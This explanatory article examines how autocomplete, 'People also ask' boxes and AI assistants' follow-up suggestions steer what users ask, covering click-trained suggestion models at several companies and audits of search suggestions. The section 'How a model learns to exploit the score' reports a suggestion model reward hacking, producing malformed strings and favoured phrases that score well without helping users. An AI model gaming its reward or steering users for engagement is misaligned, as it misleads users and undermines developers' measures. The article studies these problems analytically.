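# How suggested questions influence what people ask search engines and AI assistants

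## What suggested questions are and where they can exert influence

A suggested question is any query or question that a search engine or AI assistant offers for the user to ask, whether the user types it, clicks it or accepts it with a "yes". Suggestions appear in the search box, on the results page, and within or below an assistant's reply.

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the side effects of a newly prescribed blood pressure medicine. Below its answer, the assistant shows three suggested questions: "How long do the side effects last?", "Can I drink alcohol while taking it?" and "What are the natural alternatives?" The user hadn't planned to ask anything else, but clicks the third, reads about diet and exercise, and starts to wonder whether the prescription was necessary. The choice of suggestions affected what the user thinks, even though everything the user read was accurate. How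 often this happens and how much it matters are empirical questions, and the evidence is older and more extensive for search engines than for assistants.

### The forms of suggestion

Autocomplete is the list of suggestions that drops down from a search box while the user types. The user can select a suggestion or keep typing. In 2017, the psychologist Robert Epstein reported that Google usually showed four suggestions on computers, down from ten (*Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?*). In a 2018 explanation of the feature, Google gave the usual maximum as ten on a desktop computer and five on a phone, so the length of the list has probably changed more than once.

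Related searches and "People also ask" boxes appear on the results page after a search, and the user can scroll past both. According to Google's guide for website owners, clicking a related search opens a new page of results, while clicking a "People also ask" question expands it to show a featured snippet, a short extract from one web page. The question therefore leads to a single answer rather than a choice of sources.

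AI assistants offer similar lists of clickable follow-up questions. Gumloop, a company whose customers build AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks), shows up to three after every reply unless the customer turns them off. Gumloop's *How Do I Turn Off Suggested Follow-Up Questions in Agent Chat?* (2026) says their purpose is to "help guide the user's next question". A newer variant drafts the user's next message in the message box. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a test feature of this kind in its coding tool Codex, called "Composer predictions". The user can press Tab to accept the draft and can edit it before sending. The feature is on by default for the subscribers who have it.

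A follow-up offer, such as "Want me to turn this into a weekly plan?", is part of the assistant's own text and usually comes at the end of an answer. Users can accept it with one word or simply ignore it, though ignoring it can feel rude. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* compares walking away from such an offer to leaving a friend's message read and unanswered. The article also reports that turning off ChatGPT's "Show follow up suggestions in chats" setting did not stop the offers. The setting presumably controls only clickable suggestions, which a company can switch off separately from the text the model writes.

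An assistant asks a clarifying question, such as "Do you take any other medicines?", to learn what the user wants or what their situation is. The user replies in their own words, or skips the question and accepts a more general answer. This is the least suggestive form as long as the user writes the reply. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style*, reported in November that Google was testing multiple-choice replies to such questions in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. The user then picks among descriptions of their own situation that the system has drafted, so the clarifying question also becomes a suggestion.

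### From Google Suggest to today's assistants

Google launched its first autocomplete, Google Suggest, on 10 December 2004 as an experiment on its Labs pages, which people had to seek out. In *I've got a suggestion*, its engineer, Gibbs (2004), promised easier typing and a chance to "learn about things you haven't dreamt of". Several other search engines already had drop-down suggestions, as Search Engine Land's *Google.com Finally Gets Google Suggest Feature* noted in 2008. Google's early lists were the same for everyone. At the launch, eWeek's *Latest Google Experiment Suggests Popular Queries* reported that they were based on the popularity of searches across Google and ignored the individual's own searches. Google's current help page lists the user's past searches, language and location, and trending interest in a topic, among the factors that now shape the suggestions. Google also draws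 single words and phrases from patterns across the web.

Most visitors to Google's homepage first met autocomplete in late August 2008, when, as Computerworld reported from Google's own blog, Suggest left Labs and became the default there. Google's official history, *25 biggest moments in Search, from helpful images to AI*, can mislead because it lists autocomplete under 2004. Users could still turn suggestions off after the 2008 change, according to *"Google Suggest" becomes default search box behavior*, a post by tedster (2008) on WebmasterWorld, a forum for website owners. The post copied out the new setting, which included the choice "Do not provide query suggestions in the search box". Epstein's claim that the tool became "mandatory" that year is therefore too strong, though defaults matter a good deal because few people look for the switch. Google's help page on managing predictions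 now explains how to turn off only "some" of them, namely the personalised, trending and related ones.

Related searches reached Google's results pages at about the same time. *Improving Search and discovery on Google* (Galvez, 2017) dates them to "almost 10 years ago" and calls "People also ask" a more recent addition. Galvez, a Google product manager, recommended both as ways to find things users had not thought to ask about. Four months later, Google described autocomplete in nearly the opposite way, calling its entries "predictions" and no longer "suggestions" because they were meant to complete a search the user already intended.

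Google added generative AI to Search as an experiment in 2023 and advertised natural ways to ask follow-up questions as part of it. By late 2026, AI systems were initiating more of the exchange. OpenAI's Codex was drafting users' messages, and in October OpenAI began a test in which its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, send users text messages unprompted. These messages don't have to include suggested questions, but they let the system control when a conversation starts.

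### From generation to belief

Every form of suggestion follows the same steps. A system generates candidates, filters them and shows some of them. The user notices one and selects it, the system answers, and the answer may change what the user believes or does. Influence can enter at each step, and its source differs between steps.

When a system generates suggested questions, its source material limits what it can suggest. Google starts from other people's searches, so it shows new users common questions and rarely unusual ones. Gumloop bases its follow-up questions on the conversation so far. If a system also learns from clicks, earlier users' choices help determine what later users see.

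Google filters out predictions that its systems classify as hateful, violent or sexually explicit, along with any that convey potentially hazardous medical claims or a position for or against a politician or party. In a 2020 post, Google added predictions that are unlikely to lead to much reliable content, such as rumours after a major news event. These grounds are sensible, but Google acknowledged in the same post that the filters may block some useful predictions, and replied that anyone can still type the full query and get results. That helps users who already have a question in mind, but does little for those who read the list to find out what they could ask, because they can't see that a question is missing.

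Epstein argues that a search engine could sway voters by removing negative suggestions about one candidate but leaving those about the rival, because searchers would then drift towards pages that favour the first. In Epstein's experiments, each with groups of 300 Americans, a negative suggestion in a list drew far more clicks than a neutral one, which supports part of this argument. The experiments do not show that any search engine has removed suggestions in this way.

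Showing suggestions also means choosing how many to show, in what order and in what words. Order matters because of position bias, the tendency to click items higher in a list regardless of what they say. In Epstein's second experiment, the negative suggestion attracted more clicks the higher it appeared. Outsiders can usually observe only what appears on the screen. An audit, in which they systematically send a system chosen inputs and record what it returns, can establish which suggestions appear for which inputs, but not who reads or follows them.

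A suggestion can have an effect as soon as the user notices it, before any click. Someone who types a neighbour's name and sees "arrested" after it may conclude that the neighbour has been arrested. Google acknowledged in a 2020 post that people might take predictions for assertions of fact. It also explained that its stricter rules for named individuals, in force since 2016, exist because people might form an impression of someone from predictions alone.

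Two measures describe how often users take the suggestions they are shown. The click-through rate (CTR) is the share of displayed suggestions, or of displayed lists, that users click. Take-up counts every suggestion that users follow, whether by clicking or by replying, as when they answer "yes" to a follow-up offer. The design of the button affects both. In 2008 another member of the WebmasterWorld forum complained that choosing a line in Google Suggest started the search at once, which left no chance to add a word. With the Codex predictions, users can edit a suggestion before sending it, which gives them a better chance of turning it back into their own question.

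A search results page offers several sources to choose from, while an assistant composes one reply, and many users look no further. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tracked the browsing of a consenting panel in the United States and Great Britain during February 2026. In 34.1 per cent of sessions that included an assistant such as ChatGPT, users visited no outside web page or search engine. The comparable share for the same people's ordinary search sessions was 19.5 per cent. Both authors work for a company, Scrunch AI, and do not disclose the size of the panel. Their software did not record activity in mobile apps, and people may bring different needs to assistants, so the gap does not prove that assistants keep people from looking elsewhere. It suggests, however, that a question chosen from an assistant's list will more often get its only answer from the system that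 proposed it than one chosen from a search engine's list.

### Why influence over questions differs from influence over answers

Most work on the reliability of search engines and assistants compares answers with good sources to find errors and omissions. These checks can miss influence on which questions people ask.

Suppose every suggestion the same patient sees over the next ten minutes is about drawbacks: side effects, interactions, the difficulty of stopping, natural alternatives. The patient clicks four of them and gets four answers, each accurate and balanced on its own topic. The answer on side effects even says how rare the serious ones are. The patient ends up learning a lot about what may go wrong with the medicine but nothing about what untreated high blood pressure does. The imbalance is in the set of questions, not in any single answer. Suggestions only about benefits would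 mislead the patient in the other direction and be just as hard to notice.

Users also have less reason to be on guard against a suggested question than against a doubtful claim, because a question makes, or seems to make, no claim they could disagree with. Once they click it, it becomes their own line of inquiry. A third member of the 2008 forum thread expected people to treat Google's wording as the better search phrase simply because Google had proposed it. This was a guess by someone with website traffic at stake, but experiments can test it.

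### What the user would have asked otherwise

Steering is any change, good or bad, that suggestions cause in what users ask. Identifying it requires comparing what a user asked with what the same user would have asked without the suggestion, which nobody can observe. Clicks are a poor substitute because some users who click would have asked the question anyway. If 100 people see "What are the natural alternatives?" and 30 click it, the click-through rate is 30 per cent however many of them were steered. If 25 of the 30 would have typed much the same question anyway, the suggestion steered five people and only saved the others some typing. If five would have typed it anyway, the suggestion steered 25. The click-through rate also excludes anyone who reads the question without clicking and types it later.

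The people who would not have asked about alternatives fall into two groups as well. Some had another question in mind, perhaps about the dose, and the suggestion displaced it. Others would have closed the app, and the suggestion led them to ask an additional question. The forum member tedster worried about displacement as soon as Suggest reached the homepage, writing that a user might pick a common phrase from the list and "never type in their original idea for a search". Google's term "predictions" implies the opposite, that the user would have typed the same query anyway. If that were true of every accepted prediction, autocomplete would steer hardly anyone who clicks. This should be measured, ideally by withholding suggestions from randomly chosen users and comparing their questions with those of users who see suggestions.

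The benefits of suggestions divide the same way, and some involve no steering. Google's 2018 post estimated that autocomplete cuts typing by about 25 per cent on average and saves over 200 years of typing time a day. Google did not explain how it reached these figures, but people who have searched on a phone will find it plausible that autocomplete reduces typing. Another such benefit is fewer spelling errors, which Google also promised in 2008, according to ITPro's *Google ‘suggests’ new web search technology*.

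Suggested questions can also help people by steering them. A person with a vague worry and no medical vocabulary may not know how to phrase a question, and a list of well-formed ones gives them a place to start. A patient who has never heard that alcohol can interact with medicines will not ask about it, and the second button in the example could spare that patient some harm. Suggestions can help these people only by changing what they ask, so steering is not objectionable in itself. It becomes manipulation when it serves an aim other than the user's and works by means that the user does not notice or would not accept.

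## How suggestions are generated and trained on clicks

Search engines first produced suggestions by looking up what other people had searched for. AI assistants increasingly use a language model to write new questions, and several large companies have published accounts of how they train such models on clicks. How well suggestions from models trained this way serve users depends on how reliably a click indicates what a user wants or needs to know.

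### Autocomplete as a lookup in past searches

A classic autocomplete system collects candidate queries, ranks them and filters them. If a user types "blood pressure m", the system searches an index of past queries for those that start with that text and finds "blood pressure monitor", "blood pressure medication" and "blood pressure meaning". Engineers build the index in advance, so the lookup is fast enough to repeat after every keystroke.

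The simplest ranking is by popularity. If people searched for the monitor 50,000 times last month and for the medication 30,000 times, the monitor comes first. Context can change the order. A user who has just searched for the side effects of a particular drug may see the medication at the top, because earlier users who made that search often then searched for other drugs. The filter then removes near-duplicates and anything the operator's policies exclude.

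The user's choice goes back into the log, so a query can become more popular partly because the system often shows it.

Lists of related questions come from a longer version of the same process. *Leading Conversational Search by Suggesting Useful Questions* (Rosset, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes the process behind the "People also ask" box in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Software mined the search logs for thousands of candidate questions per query, a neural network ranked them, and further steps removed irrelevant questions and duplicates. Bing then showed users four of the remaining questions.

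Such systems can suggest little when a query is rare. But most of their suggestions have occurred to somebody, which is not guaranteed when a model writes the questions.

### Useful questions and clickable questions

Rosset and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, wanted "conversation-leading" suggestions, meaning questions for the step after the current one. For example, someone who looks up the price of a Nissan GT-R might next want to know about leasing one. Relevance, the usual measure of quality, did not measure this. "What is deep learning?" is relevant to a search for "transformer architecture", but someone making that search probably knows the answer already. Nearly all systems scored well on relevance by then, and users did not always prefer the more relevant suggestions.

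Rosset and colleagues therefore defined usefulness. A suggestion is useful if it leads to information of value to the user, for example by helping with the next step of a task or by opening up a topic the user may want to explore. A suggestion can fail in five ways:

- It misses the intent of the query.
- It is too specific to apply to most people who make the search.
- It asks something the user must have known before searching.
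- It repeats the query in other words.
- It repeats the answer already on the page.

About 25 professional judges labelled some 2,800 pairs of queries and suggestions, with at least five judges per pair. Two judges labelling the same pair agreed only 53 per cent of the time, so the usefulness of a suggestion is partly a matter of opinion.

When the researchers trained a ranking model on clicks alone, the judges found 24.5 per cent of its suggestions useful, against 32.0 per cent for the system Bing was already running. The share that merely repeated the user's query was 31.5 per cent, compared with 12.0 per cent for Bing's existing system. Rosset and colleagues suggest that people click better-worded versions of their own searches, so a model trained on clicks learns to offer rewordings. These save some typing but don't change what people ask about, and they take up places that new questions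 could have had.

To fix this, the researchers trained the same model on several tasks at once, keeping the total number of examples the same. The most important new task was predicting the last query in a real search session from the queries before it. They selected sessions with at least three related queries and some sign of success, reasoning that users' own next searches show where an inquiry leads. The resulting model, DeepSuggest, produced useful suggestions 43.4 per cent of the time. In a one-week live test on Bing, it drew 8.9 per cent more clicks than the old system when the box was near the top of the page and 6.4 per cent more when it was near the bottom.

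Rosset and colleagues conclude that users benefit from more useful questions. The clicks support this only indirectly, since the researchers distrusted clicks as a measure. Better evidence is Bing's overall "success rate", which rose by 0.05 per cent. The rise is small, but it may be meaningful, because changing one box on the page will hardly move a search-wide figure.

The judges also assessed each suggestion separately, so they had no label for a set of suggestions that mostly encourages one choice. For the query "bitcoin price", three of DeepSuggest's four suggestions were about buying bitcoin, and none were about the risks. The judges labelled the one about the cheapest way to buy it as useful. It is useful to someone who intends to buy, but the same suggestions encourage buying even when someone only wanted to check the price.

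The same study tested GPT-2, an early language model, for writing new questions. Judges found 37.6 per cent of its questions useful, but 41.2 per cent missed the user's intent. Three of its four suggestions for "bitcoin price" were about Bitcoin Cash, a different currency. Later language models were good enough for companies to show users generated questions.

### ByteDance's system for Cici

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, describe how ByteDance trains the suggestions in its AI assistant Cici, which shows three after a reply. In simplified notation, their objective is:

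$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathrm{E}\,[\,\mathrm{CTR}(S)\,], \qquad S \text{ written by } \pi_\theta \text{ from } h$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *S* is the list of three suggestions, *π* is the model that writes the list, *θ* stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and E means an average. CTR is the probability that the user clicks any of the three. Training adjusts the model to make its lists as likely as possible to get a click, averaged over all conversations. The formula does not account for whether the answer helped or what the user would have asked without the list.

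Training has four stages. In the first, engineers write a prompt that tells a general-purpose language model what makes a good suggestion. This gets the feature running and produces the first clicks.

The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate 100,000 good examples. A click on one suggestion doesn't show whether the two beside it were good, so the researchers trained a larger "teacher" model on the clicked suggestions alone instead of copying whole lists that had received a click. They used the teacher to generate many candidates, which they assembled into varied groups of three. In live traffic, CTR rose by 24.73 per cent with the teacher and by 11.27 per cent without it.

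In the third stage, the researchers train a reward model to predict which of two suggestions users prefer. The data are 950,000 pairs, each made up of a suggestion that a user clicked and one that the same user ignored. Because position bias distorts these choices, the researchers kept only clicks on the second or third suggestion and paired each with an ignored suggestion from higher up the list, which the user had probably seen and passed over. This also discards every case in which a user clicked the first suggestion because it was the best.

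Choices are noisy, so the reward model gives each suggestion an average score *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*. It estimates the probability that suggestion *w* beats suggestion *l* as

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_l^2)}}\right)$$

where *π* is now the number 3.14 and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Greater uncertainty pulls the result towards one half. If *w* leads by one point and both uncertainties are 1, the probability is 68 per cent. If both are 3, it drops to 59 per cent.

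The fourth stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes lists of suggestions, receives a score for each list and shifts towards whatever scores well. Yin and colleagues found the reward model far from sufficient as the only source of that score, so they combined it with several others. Rules reward the correct format, use of the user's language and little overlap between the three suggestions, and penalise suggestions that are longer than 12 words or offered in an unsafe conversation. A second language model marks down meaningless suggestions. The score also uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a given language model. Here, that model is the one that wrote the suggestions in the click data, so high perplexity is a sign that the reward model is scoring text unlike anything it learned from.

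In a seven-day live test that gave each version 5 per cent of Cici's traffic, the full system raised CTR by 34.03 per cent over the prompted model. Most of this gain came from the second stage, and the reward model and reinforcement learning together added about 7 per cent to the result from fine-tuning. The paper gives only relative gains, so clicks per hundred lists could have risen from three to four, or from 30 to 40.

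The full system was also safer than the prompted model. On 200 unsafe conversations in which the assistant should suggest nothing, it correctly declined 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the prompted model.

### How a model learns to exploit the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. When Yin and colleagues removed the perplexity term, the model sometimes produced malformed strings that scored well but were useless as suggestions. Over 100 test conversations, the full system offered 80 more useful suggestions than the prompted model, while the version without the perplexity term offered only 40 more. They did not run that version in a live test because its human ratings were so much worse.

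The paper's appendix also describes weaknesses of the reward model that are harder to spot than malformed text, because the resulting suggestions could look normal. After a request for ten questions about computers, "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" scored 3.34, while "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" scored 0.14. The two requests are much the same, but the reward model strongly favours suggestions that begin with verbs such as "make" and "add". Replacing "specific" with "concrete" in another suggestion lowered its score from 2.34 to 1.22.

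Some phrases score well in almost any conversation. For a definition of honesty written for first-grade pupils, the reward model gave "Make it more formal" a score of 2.31, higher than "Make it more engaging". Yin and colleagues point out that such scores reflect real and frequent preferences in the click data. Many users do ask for more specific or more formal text. But the reward model also favors these popular requests in conversations where they make no sense, and a model trained on its scores will learn to make such suggestions because they score well.

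The reward model's scores also become less reliable as the suggestion model is trained to raise them. On new pairs of suggestions from the original source, the reward model picked the one the user had clicked 67.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 59.0 per cent on suggestions from a model that had already been trained on reward scores.

Human evaluators catch some of the problems that the score misses. Under ByteDance's guidelines, they must reject suggestions that are off topic, false, or outdated, that repeat an earlier query, that ask for something the assistant cannot do, or that presume to know the user's feelings or opinions. But neither these guidelines nor Microsoft's usefulness labels have a category for a list of individually acceptable questions that all lean the same way.

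### Baidu's system and the loss of variety

Baidu's assistant uses more information about the user to suggest questions. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads the current question and answer, the earlier conversation, and a user profile that can include age, interests and behavioural tags. The model also reads queries that other people made in the same sessions as similar questions, which keeps its suggestions close to what people really ask.

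In the paper's sample prompt, a 35-year-old interested in fitness and healthy eating asks how intermittent fasting affects metabolism. The sample reply suggests three questions, on insulin sensitivity, the best fasting methods for beginners, and preserving muscle. None is about who should avoid fasting. This example comes from an appendix and may not be typical, but a profile that records an interest in a practice could easily lead to suggestions suited to people who have already decided to take it up.

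To train the model, Baidu first estimates the CTR of each suggestion with a separate network that has learned from 14 days of click logs. This network also takes each suggestion's position as an input, which helps it separate the appeal of a question from the advantage of standing first. The score of a list *Y* is the sum of the predicted CTRs of its *N* questions:

$$r(Y)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{p}(q_j)$$

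For each conversation, the model then writes several lists. The system discards those whose diversity falls below a threshold and takes the remaining list with the highest *r(Y)* as the preferred one, *Y^c*. The rejected one, *Y^r*, comes from lists whose score is more than two standard deviations below the average. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs by minimising

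$$-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(Y^c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y^c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(Y^r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y^r\mid x)}\right)$$

where *x* is the information the model reads, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and *β* is a scaling constant. The quantity falls when the model makes the preferred list more probable than the frozen copy does, and the rejected list less probable. Baidu multiplies it by a weight, sigmoid(*γ*[*r*(*Y^c*) − *r*(*Y^r*)]), with *γ* another constant, so that pairs with a large gap in predicted clicks count for more.

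An example with invented numbers shows why the diversity threshold exists. A patient asks about a blood pressure medicine, and the model writes three lists.

| List | Questions, with predicted CTR | r(Y) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | What are the worst side effects? (9%) Which side effects are dangerous? (8%) How bad can the side effects get? (8%) | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| B | What are the worst side effects? (9%) Why do people stop taking it? (6%) What are the natural alternatives? (6%) | 0.21 | 0.9 |
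| C | What are the worst side effects? (9%) Can I drink alcohol while taking it? (5%) How much does it lower my risk of a stroke? (3%) | 0.17 | 0.9 |

List A would be preferred on predicted clicks alone, although its three suggestions are really the same question. A threshold of 0.5 excludes A, so B becomes the preferred list. The threshold probably also increases real clicks. The three questions in A appeal to the same worried patients, so the share of users who click any of them may be closer to 9 per cent than to 25 per cent. Baidu's click predictor also takes the earlier suggestions in a list as input, so it could in principle learn to discount repeats.

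The results suggest it did not discount them enough. On general follow-up questions (Task 1 in the paper), plain DPO on predicted CTR raised CTR by 60.15 per cent over the fine-tuned model, but the diversity score fell from 85.63 to 65.73. Min and colleagues explain that suggestions with a high CTR tend to resemble one another. The full system, which also trains on pairs of lists with similar predicted CTR but different diversity, raised CTR by 70.36 per cent and kept diversity at 86.04. The pattern was the same for a second task, short suggestions for improving a piece of creative writing.

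The full system differs from plain DPO in several ways, so its extra clicks do not all come from variety. A more informative test changed the weight of the diversity component. At ten times the usual weight, the CTR gain fell by only about one percentage point. At a hundredth of the usual weight, CTR again changed little, but diversity dropped to 66.22. A company can therefore offer varied suggestions with little loss of clicks, but it has to optimize for variety explicitly.

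Baidu also defines diversity more narrowly than the word suggests. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, gave full marks to any suggestion that didn't repeat the user's question, the answer, or another suggestion. List B would score very well because its three questions are clearly different, even though all of them are about reasons not to take the medicine. List C, the only list that mentions what the medicine is for, loses because fewer people are expected to click on a question about strokes.

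The paper also does not say whether its main CTR figures come from real clicks in the online experiments it mentions or from the click predictor. Predicted and real gains can differ widely. *From Prompting to Alignment* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper about a closely related system, predicted a CTR gain of about 120 per cent for general follow-up questions, but the average gain in a seven-day live test was 63 per cent, which is still large. The predictor had been trained on clicks on the old model's suggestions and was inaccurate for lists that looked very different. It also scored longer questions higher, which would have made the suggestions longer with each round of training if the researchers had not paired lists of similar length.

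### Rewards other than clicks

Several systems from 2026 combine clicks with other signals. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that gives predicted click-through rate a weight of 0.4 in each suggestion's score. The other 0.6 depends on a language model, which checks the suggestion against a list of faults such as awkward wording or outdated content. A suggestion with even one fault gets no points for this part.

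Another reward applies to the whole list of suggestions. For each training conversation, a language model writes down the distinct purposes the user might have, and human annotators check them. The reward rises with the number of purposes the list covers, and every purpose counts equally, however popular it is. "How to learn Python" and "Python tutorials" serve the same purpose, so showing both adds little to the reward.

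This comes closer to remedying one-sided lists than Baidu's diversity score does. If "find out what the medicine protects against" is among the patient's likely purposes, the stroke question in list C earns points even if few people click it. The reward cannot do this for a purpose that nobody wrote down, so the model and the annotators who draw up the purposes have much of the influence over what users see.

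The details of the calculation matter too. Liu and colleagues estimate the chance that a list *S* covers purpose *z* as

$$P(z\mid S)=1-\prod_{q\in S}\bigl(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathrm{sim}(q,z))\bigr)$$

where sim measures how close a question and a purpose are in meaning, from −1 to 1. A completely unrelated question has a similarity of 0, which the sigmoid function turns into 0.5. Three unrelated questions thus "cover" a purpose with a probability of 87.5 per cent. Training uses only the differences between lists, so a squeezed scale can still point in the right direction, and the final evaluation avoided the formula altogether. There, human annotators found that the suggestions covered 91 per cent of the purposes on a separate list, compared with 27 per cent for a prompted model and 71 per cent for a version trained without the coverage reward.

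In a one-week live test, CTR also rose 16.7 per cent over the version Alibaba had in production. Liu and colleagues caution that CTR is a proxy for engagement and does not directly measure satisfaction or task success.

In *What to Edit Next*, another Alibaba team (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to suggest further edits to an image the user had just made. A suggestion can sound attractive but be impossible to carry out, because it refers to an object that is not in the picture or asks for a change that has already happened. Training on clicks raised the share of these faulty suggestions from 3.0 to 3.7 per cent, although experts rated the suggestions as better overall. The share fell to 0.9 per cent after the team added a reward from a model that inspects the image first and then checks each suggestion against it.

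Zhang and colleagues also report that users of the finished system saved or otherwise took away their images 16.32 per cent more often than users of the earlier prompted version. Saving an image is a better sign of success than a click, since people presumably keep images they like. A factual question about a medicine has no outcome that is as easy to record.

Other rewards cover more than clicks, but mainly to measure further use of the product. For example, in *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train ByteDance's conversation starters, which appear before the user has typed anything, with a score that combines the chance of a click with a prediction of how much the user will talk to the assistant afterwards. In the live test, the click-through rate rose by about 9.4 per cent and days of active use by about 0.2 per cent. (The abstract gives ten times the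 click-through figure because it prints the results table's per-thousand value as a percentage.) The score would be just as high whether people came back because the assistant helped them or for some other reason.

In the same study, Baidu's finding about variety also held at a second company. Ordinary preference training on user interactions cut a keyword-based measure of diversity from 28.97 to 12.94, and training that also rewarded diversity brought it back to 28.83.

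Suggestions can also be based on what users type of their own accord, rather than on clicks. In *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2024) analysed what Adobe's business customers typed next when using an assistant. About 30 per cent asked a question that expanded on the topic and 11 per cent followed up on the answer, so the system offers both kinds. Human raters then judged the suggestions.

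For clarifying questions, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a reward that runs almost opposite to engagement. An assistant that asks the user *L* questions before it answers receives

$$R = F_1 - \lambda L$$

where *F*<sub>1</sub> measures how well the information it has gathered covers what the answer needs, and *λ* is a penalty for each question. A question that yields nothing new wastes a turn and costs points. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, count it as a success that conversations about images became 39.90 per cent longer. A short conversation is not always better, because someone who is exploring a subject may want to go on. The formula also needs a known set of facts to measure coverage against, and a user with a vague worry does not come with one. It nevertheless shows that developers can train an assistant's questions on what they contribute to the answer.

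### What a click reveals

A click shows that a user found one of the few questions on the screen appealing enough to tap. Large numbers of clicks are evidence of what interests people. Microsoft's more useful questions attracted more clicks, and when Alibaba removed clicks from its reward, human evaluators liked the suggestions less.

A single click is much less informative. When Baidu trained directly on clicked and unclicked suggestions, without first using a CTR predictor to average out the noise, the CTR for general follow-up questions fell by 1.42 per cent.

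A missing click is even harder to interpret. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the starters in Xiaobu, the phone maker OPPO's assistant, which has over 150 million monthly users. A user may ignore a starter because it is low in the list or because another one is slightly better. The model also usually writes more questions than the screen shows, so some get no clicks because users never see them. The researchers therefore record only whether the list as a whole received a click, rather than labelling each suggestion good or bad. They also give less weight to the most active users, who would otherwise have a disproportionate influence on what everybody sees.

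Clicks also differ from considered judgement. On two of the three tasks in the companion paper, Min and colleagues found that training on human-annotated examples gave about the same predicted CTR as putting a few examples in the prompt. They attributed this to a gap between what annotators prefer and what users click. On the third task, creative writing, the annotated examples did help. Where the two preferences differ, a company that wants clicks has reason to favour the questions users click. But an annotator who reads the whole conversation may notice that a patient ought to ask about alcohol, even if few patients would choose that question.

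Most importantly for steering, click data doesn't record why someone clicked. The model gets the same reward whether a patient was already about to type "What are the natural alternatives?" or had no doubts about the medicine until the question appeared. Training therefore reinforces the suggestion equally whether it saved time, replaced a better question or caused a worry.

A user who doesn't click adds little more than a zero to the click data. In OPPO's live test, the new system raised the click-through rate by more than two thirds, from 0.95 to 1.61 per cent. More than 98 per cent of displays still drew no click, and the click-through rate doesn't measure whether reading the questions affected those users.

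## What audits of search suggestions have found

Search companies know which suggestions appear and how many users click them, but outsiders have to rely on audits. Most of these concern Google. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms of all kinds, 30 of which examined Google. Almost all audits of suggestions cover autocomplete, so much less is known about related questions and the follow-ups in AI assistants.

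### How an audit works

An audit begins with seed queries, which researchers enter in the search box. Researchers studying stereotypes combine the names of social groups with openings such as "why are" or "should", while those studying politicians enter the politicians' names.

The seeds limit what an audit can find. Almost any completion of "Why are old people so" will be a generalisation about old people. Researchers who use such seeds learn how an engine completes a leading question, but they can't tell how often ordinary users meet a stereotype because they have no record of how many people type those words.

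Next, software submits the seeds and saves the lists. One collection is rarely enough, because Google's suggestions change often, according to earlier research cited in *Searching for Representation* (2021). Suggestions may also vary by location. For *Examining racial stereotypes in YouTube autocomplete suggestions* (2025), Ha, Kong and Jhaver collected YouTube's suggestions three times in July and August 2023, using connections that made the software appear to be in five American states. They stayed logged out and opened a new browser window for every query, so that earlier searches couldn't affect the list. Between New Jersey and each of the other four states, 87 to 97 per cent of the suggestions matched. Location mattered little for these queries, though it would presumably matter more for a search about hospitals.

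Researchers then classify the suggestions, by hand or with software. Suggestions are harder to classify than web pages because they are only a few words long and have no author or source. For example, the YouTube suggestion "black woman can't buy a dress" reads as an insult, but the top video for it showed shop staff treating a Black customer worse than a white one and criticised them for it. Ha and colleagues looked at about ten videos for each suggestion before classifying it, which helped them understand many suggestions better than they would have from the list alone.

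### Recursive algorithm interrogation

Google's list holds at most ten suggestions, which gives an audit little data. In 2019, Ronald Robertson and three colleagues introduced recursive algorithm interrogation, a way to collect many more. The software sends a seed query, then sends each suggestion it receives as a new query, and repeats this with the new suggestions until it reaches a chosen depth.

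Robertson published the software as *suggests*, under the username gitronald, with a worked example that starts from the word "abortion". Google's first list included "abortion laws 2019", "abortion pill" and "abortion movie". The software sent each suggestion back to Google as a new query, repeating this to a depth of four and pausing for about a second between queries because search engines block faster crawlers. For every suggestion, it recorded the query that produced it, its position in the list and its depth. It then reduced each suggestion to the words it added to the query, so that "abortion laws 2019" became an arrow from "abortion" to "laws 2019" in a network of topics.

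An invented example shows how to read such a network. Suppose a search engine shows three suggestions at a time, and researchers start with the seed query "blood pressure pills". They then search for each of its three suggestions, making four queries in total. The table lists only the words each suggestion adds.

| Query | First suggestion | Second suggestion | Third suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
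| blood pressure pills | side effects | names | alcohol |
| side effects | stopping | weight gain | alcohol |
| names | side effects | price | alternatives |
| alcohol | side effects | grapefruit | stopping |

The twelve suggestions lead to only eight topics. Three of them lead to side effects, more than to any other topic, so a user is likely to see that suggestion whatever they click first. Stopping the pills isn't on the first list, but someone who clicks twice at random ends up there in two cases out of nine, as often as at side effects. None of the suggestions leads to what the pills protect against.

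Researchers use software to analyze a network of thousands of topics in the same way. PageRank, a measure that Google first developed for web pages, gives a high score to topics that someone clicking at random would keep returning to. Other programs find communities, which are groups of topics that link mostly to one another. In the example, side effects, alcohol and stopping would probably form one. These methods describe the routes that suggestions make available. The routes users take may be quite different, because users prefer the top of the list and often type something of their own.

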